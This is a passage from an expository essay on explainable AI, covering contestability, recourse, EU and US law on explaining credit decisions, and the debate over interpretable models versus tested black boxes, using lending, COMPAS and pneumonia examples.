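Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that contesting a decision is adversarial. Ana suspects an error, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find it. Changing the outcome, which the literature calls recourse, is cooperative, because she accepts the decision and trusts the advice. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question. Experts answer it from the model's track record, using validation, audits and monitoring, and the public is entitled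 to know that they have done so.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to contest such decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite conclusion. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained itself properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what a proper explanation would contain.

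In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the firm could not simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also could not refuse because the calculation was too complicated to explain. The Court added that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a set of counterfactuals. The firm also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had sent her.

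Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The judges ruled that a firm must then show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judgment overrides an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

#### Would a post-hoc explanation be enough?

The judgment doesn't mention post-hoc methods, but "actually applied" seems to require an explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting doesn't meet that requirement, because equal weighting gave a different result from the one that lost CK her contract.

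A counterfactual does better if the lender finds it by running the model it actually uses, because "We would have approved you without the missed payment" is then a true statement about that model. LIME's formula, by contrast, only approximates the model. It can give debt a coefficient of 0.25 even though Ana's debt made no difference to her refusal, so it would be strange to call the formula a principle the lender applied to her. SHAP scores come from the lender's own model, but they average over applicants who differ from Ana, and few people could work out from a score of +1/24 how the lender had treated their debt.

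Even a correct counterfactual may leave something out. Ana can't learn from the one about the missed payment that the model also used her debt. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the firm used, and the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, adds "how they have been used". A lender with a neural network would probably be safest sending a list of the data it used and several counterfactuals it had checked on the model. A lender with a small tree could send Ana her path, which is short and describes the procedure exactly.

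### What counts as evidence of a mistake

A loan applicant who understands a decision may still be unable to show that it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. It is normatively wrong if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically wrong if her chance of repaying, given her features, meets the lender's threshold for approval.

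In the lender's original trial, 50 of the 200 applicants with a missed payment repaid. If the lender approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, the evidence justifies refusing all 200, but the lender is wrong about the 50 who repaid. Ana cannot learn from any explanation of the model whether she would repay, because the model makes the same prediction for all applicants with the same features.

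People often hope to expose a model's error by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, and she rightly finds this absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some possible applications similar to hers. But the probability for her own application may still be right, and nearly every model is wrong for some applications.

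Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If the model refuses one applicant and approves another who is almost identical, either the refusal or the approval may be a mistake, or both may be correct. For example, a lender can reasonably refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone aged 18, since only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contesting a decision. The evidence has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to be strong enough to overturn the decision. An error close to Ana's case might persuade a sensible lender to review her file, even though it wouldn't entitle her to the loan.

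#### Discrimination, and who chooses the counterfactual

Some counterfactuals are strong evidence about the decision itself. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who is rejected by a model. The model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white and otherwise the same. The second counterfactual gives him grounds to demand a review, but software that looks for the nearest counterfactual might report only the first.

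A counterfactual that shows a lender or employer used a forbidden feature, such as race or age, will rarely also help the person decide what to change, because people can't change most of those features.

Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two yes/no traits and 31 for five.

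The company that chooses which of these to disclose has an interest in choosing the harmless ones. Bordt and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom to choose undermines explanations whenever the interests of those giving and receiving them conflict. Günther and colleagues cite later work in which a developer can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look innocent.

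Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing. The lender then no longer chooses the counterfactuals, but applicants still need some idea of what to test. Testing also won't uncover discrimination through a proxy such as a postcode unless someone thinks to test it.

#### Evidence beyond the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other sources of evidence, one of which is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten models on the same data by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that training starts from. All ten perform equally well, but seven refuse an applicant and three approve her. Whichever decision is correct given her features, at least three models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of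 being wrong about her.

This seems a good reason to review her case, but it doesn't show which decision is correct. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. The lender's tree and its rival both refuse Ana, so the minimum chance of error is zero, but the actual chance could be higher.

Wrong data is a simpler ground for contesting a decision. If the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name, correcting the record changes Ana's decision, and the lender can hardly object without doubting its own model. Correcting an error in Ana's debt would not change her decision. Removing the missed payment from Bea's file would not change hers either, because she also has high debt and a new job. To find out whether an error matters, an applicant needs to see her recorded data and try the corrected version on the model.

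The last source is evidence that the model has no feature for. A student accused of cheating can show her professor her handwritten notes and early drafts. Ana might be able to prove that she missed the payment because her bank's transfer system failed. A person therefore has to judge how much such evidence matters, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the result to be a negotiation.

They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this already. People clearly have the right to see their own data, and the law also lets them express their point of view about an automated decision, which fits the case of the failed bank transfer. The Court of Justice's remark about different data gives some support for letting applicants test other inputs. A right to learn how often rival models disagree is much more speculative. It would also cost more, since the lender would have to train and check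 models it never intended to use.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the act, says these must be the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, even if the lender uses a complicated model. Unlike the GDPR's right to contest, the requirement applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

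The official commentary on the regulation describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the features on which she fell furthest below that average.

The lender refuses anyone with two or more penalty points on its scorecard. Applicants who only just pass have one point, which half of them got for high debt and the other half for a new job.

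| Feature | Ana's points | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| High debt | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| New job | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The missed payment comes first and high debt second, so the lender could give Ana both as reasons. Both accurately describe how she got her points, but clearing the debt would not get her the loan. A notice like this helps her check her file for errors, but it could cost her a great deal of money if she treats it as advice about what to change.

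### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The *EU AI Act* assigns monitoring and explanation to different parties. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system once it is on the market. Article 86 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to explain individual decisions to the people they affect. If Ana's lender had bought its model from a software company, that company would have to monitor the model and the lender would have to explain its decision to Ana.

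Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the article also covers a decision by a loan officer who reads the model's recommendation before deciding. The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

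Neither article has much practical force yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the sensitive uses.

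The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, leaves the start date for Articles 72 and 86 at 2 August 2026, which has passed. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. Ana would therefore probably struggle to use Article 86 against a lender before December 2027.

The amendment also dropped the standard template for monitoring plans that the European Commission was going to impose on providers. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. Regulators may find these plans harder to compare.

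### Advice that doesn't work

Ana's nearest counterfactual under the lender's tree is useless as advice, because she can't undo a missed payment. Researchers often restrict the search to features people can change, but this doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose the lender uses the rival model, which would approve Ana if she cleared her debt. She takes a better-paid job to pay it off faster, and reapplies with low debt. The rival model refuses everyone who is new in a job, so it refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct, but it applied only if her debt changed while everything else stayed the same.

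Huang and Grote attribute this objection to Karimi and colleagues (2021), who point out that a counterfactual describes a different input but not the actions that would produce it. Karimi and colleagues recommend searching instead for the smallest effective action, using a causal model of how each feature affects the others. The lender would then have to know how paying off a debt affects a person's job and savings, which it may not be able to learn from its records of past loans.

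#### Approval without repayment

For Freiesleben and colleagues, good recourse helps the applicant repay the loan as well as get it. The rival's advice that Ana clear her debt fails this test if everyone with a missed payment defaults, as in the earlier comparison with the tree. She would then get the loan and default on it, which could leave her worse off than the refusal did.

If Ana cleared her debt with money borrowed from her brother, her record with the lender would improve while her finances stayed much the same. The model can't distinguish this from a real improvement in her finances, because it has learned only associations.

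#### When the lender retrains its model

Advice can also become outdated because other people follow it. Suppose the rival model assesses 400 applicants, 50 with each combination of features. It approves 150 of them, and 50 of those default. The lender now tells the 50 people in Ana's position to clear their debts, and 30 of them do before the next round of applications. The other applicants are the same as before.

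The rival also approves those 30, and all of them default because they have missed payments. It has now approved 180 people, 80 of whom default, which raises the default rate among approved applicants from 33% to 44%. The risk officer sees the rise and investigates.

Before the advice went out, both models were right about 350 of these 400 people (87.5%). If the lender tests them now and learns what happens to everyone, it finds that the tree is still right about 350, but the rival is right about only 320 (80%). The lender sensibly switches to the tree. Because the tree refuses everyone with a missed payment, the lender still refuses Ana after she has spent the year saving and cleared her debt.

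Everyone here acted reasonably. The explanation was true when the lender sent it, and monitoring worked as it should. But Ana needed a promise about a future decision, and an explanation describes only the model that made the previous decision. The lender could solve this by guaranteeing approval to anyone who follows its advice within a year, provided it only gives advice that also makes people more likely to repay. Otherwise, it will be promising loans to people it expects to default.

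### Deciding whether to follow a model

A loan officer who reviews the model's recommendations can learn from monitoring that 80% of them are right, but not which ones are wrong. She might hope that explanations would help her identify the wrong ones.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of a model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If she accepts them all, she makes 80 correct decisions. If she overrules 10 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones, she makes 86. If she overrules 10 of each, she makes 80 again. Explanations help only if they make her better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If they only make her trust the model more, she will overrule fewer of both.

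Experiments give little reason to expect that transparency alone will help people use a model's predictions well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model, whose workings were visible to some participants and hidden from others. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Participants who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

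*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transparency makes people more willing to use a model. In the preregistered online experiment, 280 people each made 20 predictions of how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw graphs of how the model used each of its six features, such as the temperature and the time of day.

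The researchers also varied how much control people had. Two groups had to decide in advance whether to use the model. In the first group, people who chose the model had to use its predictions unchanged, while in the second they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group did not have to decide in advance and could change the predictions freely.

| Comparison | Chose to use the model | Average error (bicycles) |
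|---|---|---|
| Saw the graphs | 63.9% | 108.8 |
| Did not see the graphs | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Could not adjust | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Could adjust freely | – | 100.0 |

Being able to adjust the predictions clearly affected both measures. The graphs had no statistically significant effect on either, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The true effect of the graphs on use of the model could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

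The study's design limits how far the result applies to a loan officer. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model. The graphs also explained the model as a whole, not any particular prediction. An officer with an explanation of each case might do better, or she might miss more mistakes because she has even more to read.

However, 68 of the 280 participants had a lower average error than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, instead of showing them a fixed picture. A loan officer could then test her doubts about a case before deciding, much as Huang and Grote would let applicants do after the decision.

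## Interpretable models, or black boxes that have been tested

A loan officer who can change the inputs can test a model that she can't read. Rudin would rather give her a model that she can read. Her argument has three steps:

1. An explanation that is simpler than a black box must be wrong about it somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, the lender could discard the black box and let the explanation make the decisions.
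2. For many high-stakes decisions, people can build an interpretable model that predicts as well as the black box.
3. Where such a model exists, a black box with explanations adds a source of error and no accuracy.

She concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they perform as well as black boxes. She accepts that some fields may need a black box, but says she has not found such a field in her work on health care, criminal justice, power grids and credit.

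### Does an explanation have to hold everywhere?

The scorecard makes all the same decisions as the lender's first two-unit network, so it explains the network perfectly. Once the lender has the scorecard, it has no use for the network.

Most explanations of a black box don't match it completely. If a simple model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which. A simple model can also agree with the black box for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may instead use features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the formula approximates its scores but misdescribes how COMPAS computes them.

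Rudin's criticism applies to explanations that are themselves models, such as LIME's formula. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the network is correct but incomplete, since it can't be used to predict decisions about other applicants, and it may be all Ana needs. The criticism matters more to a risk officer, who has to anticipate thousands of future decisions and needs an explanation that holds for all of them.

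Researchers can also measure how much an approximation gets wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns a method's explanations into a predictor and compares that predictor's accuracy with the black box's. The gap was small on the paper's datasets, which favours keeping an accurate black box and explaining it. But the paper also illustrates Rudin's warning that engineers have to debug the explainer as well as the model. A coding choice that looked obvious had reversed the direction of every LIME explanation. The researchers caught the mistake during development and now test LIME on a model whose output they know rises with one feature.

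*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even explanations that only approximate a black box can improve doctors' working knowledge of it, make doctors more accurate when they use it, and help them justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy depends on doctors using explanations well, and experiments with transparent models suggest that they may not.

### A three-rule rival to COMPAS

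Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy is a list of three rules that does about as well as COMPAS. A program called CORELS searched criminal records from Broward County, Florida, for the if-then list with the best balance between errors and length. It took less than a minute to find this one:

| Check in this order | Prediction for the next two years |
|---|---|
| A man aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
| Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | arrest |
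| Anyone with more than three prior offences | arrest |
| Everyone else | no arrest |

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The list needs three facts about a defendant, while COMPAS needs more than 130. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms for the list. A judge can also see that the list doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Neither does COMPAS, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

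The comparison is weaker evidence about complicated models. Experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could follow its formula if the company published it. The three rules are therefore a good argument against paying for a secret formula, but they don't show that simple models can match complicated ones. Matching COMPAS is also a modest achievement, since the five-leaf tree that other researchers built from the COMPAS data was right only 67% of the time.

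In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better than interpretable models on this data. Her team entered an interpretable model instead, against the instructions, and won a prize.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because the data are limited, many different models may fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, a simpler model can probably approximate some of its members closely enough to belong to the set too.

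In the lender's trial, the tree would have classified 320 of 400 applicants correctly (80%). A single rule, "refuse anyone who has missed a payment", would have classified 300 correctly (75%). The Rashomon set includes this rule if the margin is five percentage points, but not if it is two. The rule would approve 50 people whom the tree refuses, and 35 of them defaulted. Whether the rule counts as "nearly as good" depends on how much money the lender can afford to lose.

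Rudin hypothesises that when many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable, but a large set of such models doesn't guarantee this. Engineers can train many networks that recognise photographs about equally well, but nobody has found a short list of rules that does the same.

Models in the set can also disagree about individuals, as the lender's tree and its rival do. Rudin considers the variety an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find easiest to read. But their choice also affects who gets a loan.

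### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Most comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature with its own meaning. The strongest interpretable competitor is often an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve:

```
score = constant + f1(feature 1) + f2(feature 2) + ...
```

The model scores an applicant by adding up one number from each curve, so people can examine the curves one at a time. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft, builds these curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features.

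The table below compares EBMs with black boxes by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with heart disease, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. XGBoost combines many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Task | EBM | XGBoost | Another black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular screening | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.844 (TabICL) |
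| Predicting income | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.903 (random forest) |
| Heart disease | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.890 (random forest) |
| Card fraud | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.950 (random forest) |

The screening figures come from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that was trained on many other tables and takes the new table's labelled cases as part of its input. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the EBM was equivalent to eight of its nine competitors, and the ninth, another foundation model, did slightly worse. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

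In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) took the other three rows from the documentation of the software that implements the EBM, so those results may be biased in the EBM's favor. When they ran the EBM themselves, its AUC for heart disease was 0.887, slightly below the random forest's.

Black-box models sometimes predict more accurately than interpretable ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. This means that the black box ranked 8.3% of pairs of one positive and one negative case in the wrong order, compared with 10% for the additive model, a difference that could matter in a hospital.

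The choice of interpretable model matters too. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It equalled XGBoost on two and was slightly behind on three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes/no predictions like the lender's. A dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would perform best, so a lender has to try several.

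Comparing models on a fixed dataset may also understate the value of a readable model. In Rudin's project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results let the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

### Images and language

As with the handwritten digits, a short rule about pixels would tell people very little. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep networks as generally the best models when data are plentiful, except on tabular data, where boosted trees generally beat them. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) expect that limiting developers to models people can explain would reduce accuracy in image recognition and genetic analysis.

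For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the list of matching parts is part of the computation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and a person who sees two matching heads may not know what made the network score them as similar.

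Steerling-8B shows that a language model can make its predictions through named concepts with a small loss in performance. It is far smaller than the leading language models, so Rudin's claim about accuracy remains untested for those.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came from a large American research project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

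The problem had shown up in a less accurate model made of if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But using this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed would have meant sending them home.

Good overall accuracy had hidden the danger. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted they would survive was usually right.

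The researchers knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project used a logistic regression model instead. That model had learned the same pattern for asthma, but the researchers could change the weight by hand.

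Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model roughly matched the network. The new model also associated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained the last two as well. An expert could delete any of these terms or redraw its curve.

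Doctors could easily question the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they might mistake a less familiar error for a discovery. An edited model also needs new tests, because it would probably look less accurate on the old data, where asthma patients did survive more often, and those data can't show how the same patients would have fared at home.

### The case for testing instead

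Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts that the original additive model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. A defender of black boxes can instead conclude that the mistake was using a model that answered one question to answer another, and that the remedy is to test each model on the exact decision it will support and forbid other uses.

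Doctors already trust some drugs because they have seen them work, without knowing exactly how. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to perform drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would stop it returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

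This argument is strongest where a black box predicts better. Suppose a readable model finds 88 of every 100 tumours and a black box finds 92. A hospital that uses the readable model will miss four more tumours per 100, and a clear explanation of each error won't help those patients.

Babic and colleagues agree with much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations, which they say provide only "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation. But they conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations of black boxes and put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. The trials should measure how well a device performs when its intended users operate it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also doubt that current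 explanations help with decisions about individual patients, though they see some use for them in examining a model as a whole.

When Babic and colleagues made the comparison with drugs, it described an ideal more than actual practice. Makers had brought most AI medical devices to the American market by showing that the devices were substantially equivalent to existing ones, usually without a clinical trial. Monitoring after approval can't fully make up for the lack of trials, since outcomes may arrive late or never.

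### What a trial cannot tell a doctor about one patient

A trial estimates how often a model is right, but a doctor has to decide whether it is right about a particular patient. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue that even rigorous validation can't prevent a loss of control. They fear that clinicians will merely carry out whatever a proven system recommends. They called explainable AI "our main tool" against this danger, but changed this to "a useful tool" in the 2025 published version.

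Cinà and colleagues think explanations and trials can be used together. Explanations can make trials more efficient, because developers can discard an implausible model before testing it on patients. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI models and drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. An AI model can fail in ways that a pill can't, for instance when a hospital changes how it records its data.

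How much an explanation helps a doctor with one patient depends on the type of data. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. But if an explanation based on health records picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, she knows what those numbers mean. She might notice that the model treated a worrying test result as harmless, and decide not to trust the model for this patient. If many doctors reported such doubts, the hospital might discover a general fault in the model.

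This is a good reason to show doctors how a model reached its prediction, but only if the account is accurate. An additive model's curve for glucose shows how the prediction would change if the patient's glucose were different, as long as the other features stay the same. A SHAP score doesn't reliably show this. Health records are also tabular data, on which additive models often perform as well as black boxes. Rudin's alternative is therefore a good fit for the best example in favour of explanations, and Cinà and colleagues themselves recommend a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

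### Readable models and false confidence

People may think they understand a readable model better than they do. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves in their models show correlations, not causes, and that a curve may change if another feature is added or removed. In their pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an accident of the data. A reader could easily invent a medical reason for either jump.

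A model can also be transparent without being readable. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, describe a loan model that multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power. The whole formula is visible, but few people could use it to explain a refusal. They reduced it to a seven-feature rule that uses only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. Across four financial datasets, such simplifications sometimes changed a model's ranking of people more than they reduced its accuracy. The short rule can therefore be a good model but a poor explanation of the original. A lender that wants to show applicants the short rule should also use it to make the decisions.

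*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) compares three responses to black boxes in medicine: explaining them afterwards, trusting them because they are reliable, and building interpretable models from the start. It presents the third as the most promising, both for making models work in new settings and for helping doctors use them.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides partly agree about tabular data. Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, and Rudin objects to black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

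Rudin suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, under which a company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The weaker rule would be a real burden on companies, because building a good interpretable model takes expertise and computing time. But without it, a hospital may not know whether the black box it is buying is any more accurate than a model its doctors could understand.

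People also disagree about how much reading a model helps. In the pneumonia project, experts studied a model before anyone used it on patients and found a fault that the test data had hidden. The discouraging experiments with transparent models involved people who were using a model to make predictions, not experts checking it before launch. The case for having experts read a model before launch is therefore stronger than the case for expecting doctors or loan officers to catch its errors afterwards. But one project can't show how often expert reading finds such faults. A clinical trial might have found this one too, though possibly only after patients with asthma had died at home.

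How much a system decides by itself also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Part of the dispute is about fairness, which accuracy figures don't measure. Babic and colleagues would accept a black box that detects irregular heartbeats, but not one that decides which patients receive a limited number of dialysis machines. For the dialysis decision they want an interpretable model, even if it is less accurate, because they argue that a fair procedure requires clear rules and reasons that people can know in advance. A loan matters less than dialysis, but Ana's lender is also deciding who receives a benefit, and it may have a legal duty to give her reasons. Since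 interpretable models matched black boxes on FICO's credit data, the lender has little reason, on either side's argument, to replace its tree with a network.
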